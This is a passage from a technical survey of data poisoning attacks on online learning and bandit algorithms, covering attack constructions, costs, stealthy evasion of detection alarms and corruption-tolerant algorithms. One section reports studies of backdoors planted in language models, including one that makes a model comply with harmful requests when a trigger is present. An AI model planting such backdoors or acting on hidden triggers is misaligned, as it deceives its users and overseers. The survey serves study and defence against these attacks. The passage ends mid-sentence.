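In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) found a similar effect in supervised learning. They trained classifiers on a stream of examples, updating after each one, and let an adversary that knew the whole stream alter a limited number of examples. One of their attacks makes some of its alterations at the start of the stream and spreads the rest evenly over what follows. In tests on four data sets, attacks that took account of the order of the examples did significantly more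 damage than attacks that ignored it. Classifiers whose step size shrank quickly were more vulnerable, presumably because later examples could no longer change them much.

In this setting, the order of the data matters even though the learner has no influence on it. The classifier keeps receiving uncorrupted examples whatever it predicts, and it can use them to correct itself if its updates are still large enough. Successive elimination, by contrast, receives no more data about A after eliminating it.

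### Backdoors in language models

Language models learn from a fixed collection of text, yet a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. This looks like a counterexample to the rule that a tiny share of false data does little harm. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

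Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

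Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50.

The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

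The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage when developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and the model still refused when the trigger was absent. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

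These results have limits. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoors, and those planted in pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour they trigger as low-stakes. The more recent *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports backdoors with more serious effects that did survive later training on clean data, while scores on ordinary tests hardly changed.

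None of this contradicts Kearns and Li, because their theorem is about average error on ordinary inputs. If one prompt in ten million contains the trigger and the model fails on every such prompt, the backdoor adds only one in ten million to the average error. In one test by Souly and colleagues, a poisoned model's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks stayed within about one percentage point of the original model's. A backdoor is dangerous because the attacker can supply the trigger at any time.

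*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) explains mathematically why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. For example, a spam filter might give every feature of an email a weight and add up the weights. An attacker takes spam messages, inserts an odd character that never occurs in ordinary emails, and labels the messages as legitimate. To fit these examples, the filter gives the character a large weight in favour of "legitimate". Because ordinary emails never contain the character, the weight doesn't affect them and they provide no evidence against it.

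Manoj and Blum prove that the number of poisoned examples needed in such a case depends on how flexible the class of rules is and how reliable the backdoor should be, but not on the number of clean examples. The attack requires spare capacity, meaning that the learner must be able to fit arbitrary labels on unusual inputs without changing its answers on normal ones. They show that some learning problems have no spare capacity, which makes this kind of backdoor attack impossible.

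Clean data without the trigger can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists from prompts without the name to the fine-tuning data, the model gave German answers to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. They suggest that the ordinary lists let the model link German to the name instead of to the task of writing numbers. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned lists.

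Backdoors and attacks on bandits both work where honest data are missing. No honest email contains the spam filter's odd character, so honest emails can't correct what the filter has learned about it. The website could get honest data about A from any visitor, but it stops collecting them once it drops A. A backdoor affects only inputs with the trigger, while the site shows the inferior advertisement to every visitor who comes after the attack.

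## How a few false rewards can steer the learner

Once a strong adversary has made advertisement A look worse than B, the site rarely shows A, so the adversary rarely has to act again. Most published attacks on bandits rely on this to make the learner pull an inferior arm, called the target arm, in almost every round.

### An attacker who knows the true means

Jun and colleagues begin with an attacker who knows every arm's mean reward. In the running example, A has a click rate of 0.6 and B, the target, has a click rate of 0.5. Each time the site shows A, the attacker lowers the reward by the gap of 0.1 plus a margin m. If m is also 0.1, the attacker must remove 0.2 clicks per view of A, which it can do by erasing one click in three. A's click rate then appears to be 0.4.

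The attack works on any learner whose expected regret grows like log T on every problem of this type:

1. When the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward so that the arm's mean appears to be m below the target's. It never changes the target's rewards.
2. The learner now receives the rewards of an honest problem in which the target is the best arm and every other arm is worse by at least m.
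3. In that problem, the learner's regret is at most c log T for some constant c. Each pull of another arm adds at least m to it, so there are at most c log T/m such pulls.
4. The attacker pays only for those pulls. If D is the largest amount by which any arm's true mean exceeds the target's, each pull costs at most D + m, and the whole attack costs at most (D + m) × c log T/m.

All the other pulls go to the target arm. A better learner takes less corruption to attack because it is quicker to stop pulling arms that look inferior.

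For UCB, the number of pulls follows from the index. If an arm's recorded average is m below the target's, UCB returns to it only while its bonus, 3σ√(log t/N), is larger than m. Over T rounds this allows about

9σ² log T/m²

pulls, or slightly fewer because the target has a small bonus of its own. With m at 0.1, the site shows A about 2,800 times in a million page views and the attacker erases about 560 clicks. B gets the other 997,200 views, which costs the site almost 100,000 clicks.

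With a larger margin, the attacker needs to erase fewer clicks. If the attacker erases every click on A, m rises to 0.5. UCB then shows A only about 120 times, and the attacker erases about 72 clicks.

The attacker could also put B ahead by raising B's rewards, but lifting B's apparent click rate to 0.7 would require a false click in a fifth of B's 997,000 or so views, nearly 200,000 in total. This number grows in proportion to T, so Jun and colleagues lower the other arms' rewards instead.

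Real attackers seldom know the arms' mean rewards. They could subtract the same fixed amount from every reward of a non-target arm, but Jun and colleagues show that this succeeds only if the amount is larger than D. If the attacker subtracts 0.05 from A's rewards, A still looks better than B, at 0.55. If it subtracts far more than the gap, it may change the rewards more than necessary.

### Estimating the means during the attack

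The main contribution of Jun and colleagues is an attack that works without this knowledge. The attacker sees each reward before changing it, so it can keep its own record of honest averages. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's honest average stays within

β(N) = σ√(2 log(π²KN²/(3δ))/N)

of its true mean throughout the run, where N is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. For two advertisements and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.27 after 100 views and 0.03 after 10,000.

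Whenever an ε-greedy learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to put that arm's recorded average 2β below the target's, where β is computed from the target's pulls. The margin is 2β because the target's average might currently be too high by β and later be too low by β. The target therefore keeps the highest recorded average, and the learner pulls it in every round in which it does not explore.

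The attacker can't prevent exploration. If ε shrinks like cK/t, where c is a constant, the learner explores each non-target arm about c log T times. Jun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the total cost is on the order of

(sum of the gaps to the target) × log T + σK√log T

ignoring factors of log log T. The gaps here count only arms that are better than the target.

In a test of the attack, two arms had normally distributed rewards with means 0.1 apart and a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds, ε-greedy pulled the target arm 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. In both cases, the arm that looked worse to the learner received about six pulls, which is what one initial pull and exploration at a rate of 1/t would produce. The attack therefore reversed the learner's choice in every round except those initial and exploratory pulls.

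An attack on UCB needs an extra margin m, because UCB's bonus can make it pull an arm again even when that arm's average is lower. Jun and colleagues prove that with this margin, UCB pulls each non-target arm at most 2 + 9σ² log T/m² times, almost the same as when the attacker knows the means. With m close to σ, the total change to the rewards is again on the order of log T. In a simulation of ten million rounds, UCB pulled the target arm in all but two rounds under attack, compared with 156 times without the attack. Most of the change to the rewards came near the beginning, when a few large reductions pulled the other arm's average far down.

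If the attacker knows T in advance, it can choose a margin on the order of σ√log T. UCB then pulls each non-target arm only a few times, and the total corruption falls to the order of Kσ√log T. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) gives an attack that needs nearly the same total corruption without knowing T. The attacker increases the margin by 10% each time UCB returns to an arm, so UCB pulls that arm only on the order of log log T times.

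Zuo also proves that no attack on this version of UCB can succeed with much less corruption. With two arms, the total must be at least on the order of Δ + σ√log T. For ε-greedy with ε shrinking like 1/t, the minimum is on the order of Δ log T, because exploration keeps producing true rewards that the attacker has to falsify. Zuo therefore suggests that UCB may be the easiest of the common algorithms to exploit.

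These attacks keep the total change to the rewards very small, but they need individual rewards that many real systems would never accept. After one view, an advertisement's bonus in the running example can reach 3σ√log T, or about 5.6 by the end of a million rounds. To keep UCB from ever returning to A, the attacker would have to report a reward of about −5.1 for a visit that can only end in a click or no click. Zeng and colleagues object that a system would filter out or flag such values. Jun and colleagues themselves say that bounded rewards need a new analysis. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the attacker can't make the margin grow with T, so the total change needed returns to the order of log T, as with the 72 erased clicks above.

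### Attacking an unknown or unseen learner

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) describes an attacker who doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses. When the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker estimates how far that arm's mean lies above the target's, adds a safety margin β for each of the two arms, and subtracts the total from the reward. If the total is negative, the attacker leaves the reward unchanged.

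Liu and Shroff prove that this attack steers any learner whose regret is logarithmic with probability at least 1 − δ. The attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and the total change it makes to the rewards is on the order of log T times the sum, over the non-target arms, of the gap plus 4β(1). A learner that resists such an attacker must therefore give up logarithmic regret. In simulations over 100,000 rounds, this general attack changed the rewards slightly more than the specialised one did against ε-greedy, and much more against UCB.

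A weak adversary would seem to have to falsify A's reward in every round. Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, in *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2021), avoid this by corrupting only the start of the run. Their attack keeps all rewards between 0 and 1 and has three phases:

1. For the first C₁ rounds, every arm pays 0. All arms look equally bad, so the learner tries each about equally often and collects many false zeros from the best arm.
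2. For the next C₂ rounds, the target pays 1 and every other arm still pays 0.
3. The attacker stops, and all further rewards are honest.

In their simulation, the best arm has a mean of 0.9, the target has a mean of 0.8, and the run lasts 50,000 rounds. A first phase of 34 rounds and a second of 66 were enough to steer UCB to the target. Their version of UCB uses a bonus of √(log T/N). After the first phase, the best arm has about 17 zeros, so its index is 0 + √(10.8/17), or just under 0.80. The target's average starts high and then settles near its true mean of 0.8, and its bonus keeps its index above the best arm's. UCB almost never returns to the best arm, although the attacker has corrupted only 0.2% of the rounds.

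Xu and colleagues prove that attacking UCB or Thompson sampling in this way takes on the order of K log T/μ² corrupted rounds, where μ is the target's mean. A target that rarely pays anything is therefore expensive to promote. For ε-greedy with a fixed ε, the number is on the order of εT/μ + K, up to logarithmic factors. More generally, they show that every sublinear-regret algorithm that decides only from each arm's average and number of pulls can be led into linear regret on some problem. (They also assume that a higher average never makes a pull less likely, and that more pulls never make an apparently inferior arm more likely.)

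Exp3 is an exception because it doesn't choose arms by their average rewards. Its clean regret exceeds its corrupted regret by at most 2C, where C is the number of corrupted rounds, so both regrets stay sublinear if C does.

### Steering Exp3

Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, use a strong adversary to steer Exp3 toward a target arm. Throughout learning, whenever the learner pulls any other arm, the attacker raises that arm's loss (1 minus the reward) to the maximum of 1. It leaves the target arm's loss unchanged, provided that this loss is always at least some amount ρ below 1.

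On the falsified losses, each pull of a non-target arm adds at least ρ to the regret. Exp3 guarantees that this regret is at most on the order of √T, so it pulls non-target arms at most on the order of √T/ρ times, and the attacker changes the loss by at most 1 each time. Exp3's guarantee still holds because the target is the best arm on the falsified losses.

This doesn't contradict the result that Exp3 still works under sublinear corruption, because Ma and Zhou count only changes to pulled arms. A weak adversary would have to plan the same changes for the other arms in all T rounds.

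If the target's loss can be as high as 1, raising the other losses isn't enough. The attacker also lowers the target's loss to at most 1 − t^(−1/4) in round t, which makes the target slightly better than the other arms. This reduction shrinks over time, so the total change to the losses grows like T^(3/4), still more slowly than T. For a learner with regret on the order of T^α, the total change grows like T^α in the easier case and T^((1+α)/2) in the harder one. Ma and Zhou also prove that an attack that works on every learner with such regret must change the losses by a total on the order of at least T^α.

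They tested both cases with two arms over a million rounds. The target's loss was always 0.5 in the easier case and 1 in the harder one, while the other arm's loss was always 0. Without an attack, Exp3 pulled the target in 1.5% of rounds in the easier case and 0.8% in the harder one. They also attacked ExpRb, a more robust version of Exp3 that needs a corruption budget set in advance.

| Learner | Budget it assumes | Target pulls, easier case | Attack cost | Target pulls, harder case | Attack cost |
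|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | none | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| ExpRb | 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| ExpRb | about 16,000 | 89.7% | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| ExpRb | about 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

Against ExpRb, the attack used up to 25 times as much corruption and was less effective. In every test, the corruption exceeded the limit assumed in ExpRb's guarantee, so the results don't contradict that guarantee.

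### Editing a stored log

Liu and Shroff also study an attacker who edits the rewards in a stored log just before the learner updates from it. The attacker wants to make the learner pull the target arm next while keeping the sum of squared changes to the rewards as small as possible. For ε-greedy, the target's average reward after the edits must exceed every other arm's average by a small margin. For UCB, the target's index must exceed every other arm's index.

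The number of pulls in the log is fixed, so each average is a linear function of the edits. The task is therefore a quadratic program with linear constraints, which standard software can solve, and Liu and Shroff prove that a solution always exists. The problem is harder for Thompson sampling because the chance of pulling the target depends on all the arms at once. They instead require that the chances of each other arm beating the target add up to at most δ. This stricter condition makes the problem convex, but the resulting edit may be larger than necessary.

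With two arms, the smallest edit that steers ε-greedy shifts all of an arm's records by the same amount, and each arm's shift is inversely proportional to its number of records. Suppose the log has 997,200 views of A and 2,800 of B. Nearly all of the shift falls on B, whose records rise by about 0.1 each, for a total of 280. Lowering A's records instead would take a total of about 99,700. Promoting the target can therefore take a far smaller total change than suppressing its rival when the learner has little data on the target.

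In 1,000 simulated trials with five arms and logs of 1,000 rounds, every attack succeeded. Liu and Shroff measured the edits by the square root of their summed squares, divided by the same quantity for the original rewards. This ratio was below 10% for ε-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB. UCB probably needs the smallest edits because it keeps the indices of all arms close together, so a small edit can change which one is highest.

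The solution may turn a reward of 0 into 0.1, which would be impossible in a log of clicks. The attacker also needs permission to overwrite genuine records.

### Adding fake records

An attacker with fake accounts can't edit records but can add them. In their suppression lemma, Zeng and colleagues show how long such records can keep UCB away from an arm. Suppose that the arm has N records, real and fake, and that its recorded average is at least m + 2β below the target's, where β again allows for chance errors in the target's average. With probability at least 1 − δ, UCB will not pull the arm again before round

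exp(N m²/(9σ²))

A neglected arm's bonus grows only like √log t, so the number of rounds needed to close a fixed margin m grows exponentially with the number of pulls already recorded for that arm. This follows from solving the earlier count of 9σ² log T/m² pulls for T. With σ = 1/2 and m = 0.3, every 58 additional recorded pulls multiply the waiting time by ten.

Suppose the site has shown A 100 times and recorded 60 clicks, and the attacker adds 220 fake non-clicks. A's average falls from 0.6 to 60/320, or about 0.19. Even at the end of a million rounds, A's bonus would be only 0.31, so its index would be just under 0.5. If B's average stays near 0.5, UCB never shows A again.

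Zeng and colleagues use the lemma to build an attack. Once the learner has pulled a non-target arm about 9σ² log T/m² times, the attack adds enough fake records with the lowest valid reward to push that arm's average reward below the threshold. This takes on the order of log T fake records per arm.

A second version adds fake records in batches of limited size, with pauses between them, since a sudden flood of bad reviews might trigger an alarm. The pauses must be short enough that the learner does not return to the arm before the next batch. The total number of fake records stays on the same order. Similar attacks work on Thompson sampling and ε-greedy, because these algorithms also limit how often they pull an arm that keeps looking inferior.

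The theorems assume that the lowest valid reward is more than 3β(1) below the target's mean. For two advertisements and δ = 0.05, 3β(1) is about 4.7, so the assumption can't hold for clicks. Zeng and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough. It uses the value of β at the moment of the attack, after the learner has collected more data on the target.

They tested the attacks on ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and converted the ratings to 0 or 1. The target was the least popular film. After a million rounds, counting real and fake records, UCB had chosen the target 99.68% of the time under both versions of the attack. The attack waits for roughly 350 real pulls of each of the other nine films, which matches most of the remaining 0.32%. When they added the same number of fake records at random times, the target's share was 0.02%.

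### Poisoning the log a learner starts from

An attacker may lose access once a system goes live. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) study this case with a learner that starts with an old log and then learns only from genuine feedback. The attacker can add fake records to the log only before launch, and wants UCB to choose the target in every round afterwards.

If the target's mean is well above the lowest possible reward, suppressing the other arms is enough, and the attack needs on the order of K log T fake records. This fails if the target almost never earns anything, because fake records cannot push a competitor's average below 0, where the target's average already is. To keep UCB away from a competitor, the attacker would then have to make the competitor's bonus as small as the target's, which would take about as many fake records per competitor as there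 are rounds.

The attacker therefore has to raise the target as well. Say that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the target's true mean is close to 0, and the attacker wants to hold its recorded average at a small height h until round T:

1. About T genuine rewards near 0 will dilute the fake ones. To keep the average at h, the attacker needs about hT fake records with a reward of 1 for the target.
2. Each competitor's average can be as low as 0, but its bonus also has to stay below h. This takes about 9σ² log T/h² records for each of the K − 1 competitors.
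3. The total is hT + 9σ²(K − 1) log T/h². It is smallest when h equals (18σ²(K − 1) log T/T)^(1/3).

At this height, the total is on the order of T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3), and the first term is exactly twice the second. Two-thirds of the fake records therefore give the target high rewards, and one-third give its competitors low rewards. Zeng and colleagues prove a matching lower bound and show that any attack using close to the minimum number of fake records must split them in nearly this way. The proof assumes that the old log has only a few genuine records for each arm.

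For ten arms, a million rounds and a σ of 1/2, the formula gives about 124,000 fake records, or 12.4% of the number of rounds. About 82,000 of them are for the target. For a billion rounds, it gives about 14 million, or 1.4%. The percentage tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, but slowly.

The experiments used MovieLens-25M and counted ratings of four stars or more as 1. The target was the film *Glitter*, with 11 positive ratings out of 669, and the competitors were the most-rated other films. Each film started with five genuine records. In every run, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after launch. As T grew, the number of fake records approached the value in the formula, and the target's share of them approached two-thirds. For comparison, the experiments also simulated an attacker who stays active after launch and lowers the competitors' rewards, but never below 0. Under that attack,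 UCB still chose other films nearly half the time after a million rounds.

The learner in these experiments treats every record in its old log as accurate. Zeng and colleagues suggest discounting, filtering or auditing old data as possible defences, but do not say how much protection these would give or how much worse a learner would perform if it used them on a clean log.

### Detecting an attack and hiding one

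*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, by Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), adds an alarm to the learner. After every pull, the learner computes an interval that extends β(N) on either side of the pulled arm's average recorded reward. If the rewards are uncorrupted, the arm's true mean lies inside all its intervals with high probability. The learner raises the alarm when an arm's intervals no longer all share a common value. The chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ.

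The UCB attack of Jun and colleagues often sets off this alarm. It leaves the first reward of each arm unchanged and then pulls the average far down, so the early and late intervals don't overlap. Wang and colleagues simulated the attack with 10 and 30 arms and detected it with high probability. The noise in these simulations was small (σ = 0.1) compared with the differences between the arms, which made a sudden change easier to detect.

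They also designed an attack that avoids the alarm. For most non-target arms, it lowers every reward by the same amount from the first pull on, so the rewards look like those of an ordinary but worse arm. For the first arm that the learner pulls, it lowers the average reward only as far as the alarm permits. If that arm's first reward exceeds the target's true mean by more than β(1), any undetected attack on UCB or ε-greedy very probably fails. If it exceeds the mean by less, the stealthy attack succeeds with high probability, and the total change to the rewards is on the order of log T. Wang and colleagues show that a stealthy attack can almost always succeed against some other learners.

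The result is of little help to a site that learns from clicks. With two advertisements and δ = 0.05, β(1) is about 1.6, and no reward between 0 and 1 can exceed the target's mean by that much. An attacker who erases one in three of A's clicks from the first visitor onwards leaves a record that looks exactly like that of an honest advertisement with a click rate of 0.4, so no test of A's rewards alone could detect the attack.

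The 220 fake non-clicks in the earlier example would also narrowly avoid triggering this alarm. A's interval reaches down to 0.33 after 100 genuine views and up to 0.35 after all 320 records, so the two intervals still overlap. A simpler check for long runs of non-clicks would catch them, since an advertisement with a click rate of 0.6 would produce 220 non-clicks in a row with a probability below 1 in 10⁸⁷. Adding the fake records in small batches wouldn't help the attacker much, because the site shows A to hardly anyone between batches and A's record still contains one long run of non-clicks. Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker can mix in better rewards to look more natural, but then needs more fake records.

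### Evidence of real manipulation

These papers test their attacks only on simulated learners, some with artificial rewards and some with rewards drawn from MovieLens ratings. None documents an attack on a bandit system in commercial use.

There is evidence that people buy the kind of feedback such an attack would need. Zeng and colleagues (2026) cite research by He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. The sellers refunded the purchase in return for a five-star review and sometimes also paid a commission. They promoted their own products, as the attack on old logs does, whereas most earlier attacks in the literature suppress competitors. The example doesn't show that anyone used fake feedback to steer a bandit algorithm.

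## Elimination algorithms that tolerate corruption

The attack on successive elimination works because the algorithm's margins account for random variation but not for false data. After 317 views of A without a click, the margins are narrow enough for the site to drop A permanently. Lykouris and colleagues fix this first for a learner that is given the corruption budget C, and then for one that isn't. Their adversary is weak, and C is the largest change in each round, summed over all rounds.

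### Wider margins for a known budget

An adversary with budget C can move the average of an arm with n pulls by at most C/n. Lykouris and colleagues add this amount to the margin, which becomes

√(log(2KT/δ)/n) + C/n

The rule for dropping an arm stays the same. The best arm now survives with probability at least 1 − δ:

1. With that probability, the average of each arm's true rewards stays within the first term of the arm's mean throughout the run.
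2. Corruption moves the average by at most C/n, so the recorded average stays within the full margin of the mean.
3. An inferior arm's recorded average is therefore at most one margin above its mean. The best arm's recorded average is at most one margin below its own mean, which is higher. The inferior arm can never lead by more than the sum of the two margins, so the algorithm never drops the best arm.

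In the running example, with C set to 200, the margin after 317 pulls is 0.88 instead of 0.25. Even a difference of 1 between the two averages would not be enough to drop A.

When nobody attacks, the protection raises the regret from about 790 to about 1,480, because the site now drops B after about 14,800 pulls per arm instead of 7,900. If an adversary uses 200 units of corruption to make A look worse, the site drops B after about 17,900 pulls per arm, for a regret of about 1,790. Lykouris and colleagues prove a much looser limit of (36 log(2KT/δ) + 6C)/Δ² pulls, or about 191,000 here.

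In general, the algorithm keeps an inferior arm until both parts of the margin are smaller than about Δ. Shrinking the first part that far takes on the order of log T/Δ² pulls, and shrinking the second takes on the order of C/Δ. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the regret from each inferior arm is on the order of log T/Δ + C.

The site also has to guess the budget correctly. If it sets C to 200 and an adversary erases every click on A, the algorithm still permanently eliminates A after about 890 false rewards, and the regret is again almost 100,000. The same widening works against a strong adversary, which a later section covers.

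### A fast copy and a slow copy

Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of successive elimination, each with its own averages and counts, so that regret does not grow with C when the data is clean. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and otherwise uses the fast copy, which has ordinary margins.

The slow copy is safer because it gets data from only a small sample of the rounds. A weak adversary doesn't know which copy the learner will use, so on average at most one of the C units of corruption reaches the slow copy. With probability at least 1 − δ, that corruption is at most ln(1/δ) + 3, or about 7.6 for δ = 0.01. The slow copy therefore needs only slightly wider margins, whatever C is.

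When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy has to drop it too. If an attack has already made the fast copy drop the best arm, the fast copy may end up with no arms, in which case the learner pulls one that survives in the slow copy.

For each inferior arm, the regret is on the order of log T/Δ on clean data, as in ordinary successive elimination, and KC log² T/Δ with corruption of up to C. The algorithm still needs C as an input, because C determines how often it uses the slow copy.

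### A race between many copies

The multi-layer race removes the need to know C by running about log₂ T copies, called layers. For a million rounds, that makes 20 layers. A round goes like this:

1. The learner picks layer l with probability 2^(−l), so it uses layer 1 in half of all rounds, layer 2 in a quarter and layer 3 in an eighth. The tiny remaining probability goes to layer 1.
2. Among the arms that survive in this layer, it pulls the one with the fewest pulls there. If none survive, it pulls an arm from the lowest layer that still has one.
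3. It updates only this layer's averages and counts.
4. If the layer drops an arm, all lower-numbered layers drop it as well.

On average, layer l receives at most C/2^l units of corruption. If C is 200, layer 8 receives less than one unit on average because the learner uses it about once in 256 rounds. The learner doesn't need to know that layer 8 is the first safe one, since any layer that finishes eliminating arms can override the faster layers.

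Suppose an adversary turns every click on A into a non-click until layer 1 drops A. With the margins from the paper, this takes about 2,200 rounds and 1,300 units of corruption. Layer 1 then shows only B. Layer 2 has received half as many false records as layer 1 and still has both advertisements. Genuine clicks eventually outweigh the false records, and layer 2 drops B after about 106,000 rounds. This also removes B from layer 1, leaving it empty, so the learner pulls A from layer 2.

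If the averages stay near their expected values, the race's total regret is about 11,500, compared with almost 100,000 for ordinary successive elimination under the same attack. On clean data, the race has higher regret, about 6,700 compared with 790, because each layer needs its own samples to determine that B is worse. By the end of the run, only the first five layers have done so.

Lykouris and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most on the order of

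the sum, over all inferior arms, of (KC log(KT/δ) + log T) × log(KT/δ)/Δ

The factor KC comes from the layers that are too fast to withstand the corruption. In the worst case, they pull the same inferior arm every time the learner uses them, until the first safe layer drops it. The safe layer needs on the order of log T/Δ² pulls of that arm before it can drop it. But the learner uses this layer only about once in C rounds, and may then pull any of K arms. So for each pull of the inferior arm in the safe layer, the faster layers can pull it about KC times.

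Corruption affects a term in the sum only if it changes the rewards of the best arm or of that term's inferior arm, so an adversary that falsifies a third arm's rewards doesn't increase that term.

### Why restarting is not enough

If all the corruption came at the start, a learner could discard the early data. Gupta and colleagues note that restarting successive elimination whenever the number of rounds doubles would be enough. The attack with 190 false rewards is over by round 634, so a restart at round 1,024 would make A a candidate again.

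However, an adversary can wait for the last restart, which comes at round 524,288 in a run of a million rounds. Another 190 false rewards would then make the site drop A for the rest of the run, causing a regret of about 47,500.

Gupta and colleagues therefore combine forgetting with a rule that no arm ever drops out completely. They call their algorithm BARBAR, short for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It divides the run into epochs and keeps an estimated gap for each arm, which starts at 1. Epoch m works like this:

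1. Each arm gets a planned number of pulls, λ/(estimated gap)², where λ is 1024 ln(8K log₂ T/δ). The length N of the epoch is the sum of these numbers.
2. In each of the N rounds, the learner draws an arm at random, with a probability proportional to its planned number of pulls.
3. At the end of the epoch, the learner divides each arm's total reward in that epoch by its planned number of pulls. This gives the arm's average.
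4. It subtracts 1/16 of the old estimated gap from each average, as an allowance for chance, and takes the highest result as a cautious estimate of the best arm's mean.
5. An arm's new estimated gap is this estimate minus the arm's average, or 2^(−m) if that is larger.

An arm with an estimated gap of 0.5 gets four times as many pulls as one with a gap of 1. Even an arm that looks very poor gets about λ pulls in every epoch, so a false estimate can't last. A good arm's estimated gap can halve from one epoch to the next, which quadruples its pulls.

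### How BARBAR makes the corruption term additive

The random draws spread the corruption evenly. Suppose the adversary spends C in an epoch of N rounds, and the learner plans n pulls of some arm. In each round, it draws that arm with probability n/N, so about Cn/N of the corruption reaches the arm's record. Divided by n pulls, this moves the average by C/N. An arm with few pulls is therefore no easier to discredit than one with many. (In the proof, the limit is 2C/N plus the allowance for chance.)

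The extra regret then follows from the sizes of the epochs:

1. The false rewards can make an inferior arm look nearly as good as the best one only if its true gap is at most on the order of C/N.
2. In the next epoch, such an arm gets at most about 4N pulls, because the largest possible number of pulls per arm grows fourfold per epoch.
3. The loss from that arm is at most on the order of C/N × 4N, which is 4C. For K arms, it is on the order of KC.
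4. The corruption has a weaker effect on later epochs. BARBAR discards the old rewards, but the old estimates still decide how many pulls an arm gets and thus how accurate its next average is. In the proof, this lingering error shrinks eightfold per epoch while the number of pulls grows fourfold, so the extra loss halves each time. All the later losses together are no larger than a constant times the first.

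The length of the epoch cancels out, and so does the gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most on the order of

KC + the sum, over all inferior arms, of log T × log(K log T/δ)/Δ

C multiplies the whole sum of log² T/Δ in the race's regret bound, whereas BARBAR's bound adds C in a separate term. This difference matters most when the gaps are small. Gupta and colleagues consider gaps of √(K/T), where regret is on the order of √(KT) even with clean data. BARBAR can then tolerate corruption on the order of √(T/K) without a noticeable increase in regret. For ten arms and a million rounds, that is about 316 units, ignoring constants and logarithms.

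BARBAR's constants are too large in practice. For two advertisements and a million page views, λ is about 10,600. The estimated gaps of A and B would stay equal until about round 1.8 million, so BARBAR would show each advertisement half the time for the whole run. Its regret would be about 50,000 even with no attack. The constant 1024 makes the proof work, but a practical version would need a much smaller one.

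### Removing the factor K

No learner can guarantee clean regret below the order of C, so the KC term in BARBAR's bound leaves a gap of a factor of K. Gupta and colleagues asked whether an agnostic algorithm could close this gap. They also gave an example in which BARBAR's regret reaches the order of KC.

Suppose that one of ten arms always gives a reward of 1 and the other nine always give 0. After a few epochs, BARBAR spends almost all its pulls on the good arm. In one late epoch, the adversary reports 0 for the good arm in every round, so the total corruption C equals the length of that epoch. All ten arms then look the same, and each gets about 4C pulls in the next epoch. The pulls on the nine bad arms add about 36C to the learner's regret.

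The adversary has made the next epoch about 40 times as long as the corrupted one. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, prevent this by setting the length of every epoch in advance. Their algorithm, BARBAT, adds "Best Arm gets Trust" to the older name:

1. Epoch m lasts Kλ4^(m−1) rounds, whatever the rewards have been. Here λ grows slowly from epoch to epoch.
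2. Every arm except the current leader gets λ/(estimated gap)² planned pulls, as in BARBAR.
3. All remaining pulls go to the leader, the arm with the highest average in the previous epoch.

Each epoch is between 4 and 14/3 times as long as the one before. If the adversary sets the good arm's rewards to zero for a whole epoch of length C, the learner can lose at most about 4.7C in the next epoch, however many arms there are.

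Giving the leader all the spare pulls is risky, because an inferior arm may lead by chance. BARBAR keeps the error probability δ fixed for the whole run, while BARBAT lowers it in each new epoch to at most 1 divided by the length of that epoch. Even if an error meant losing all the reward in that epoch, the expected loss from such errors would be at most 1 per epoch. Setting δ this way also means the learner doesn't need to know T.

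Hu and Chen prove that the expected regret is at most on the order of

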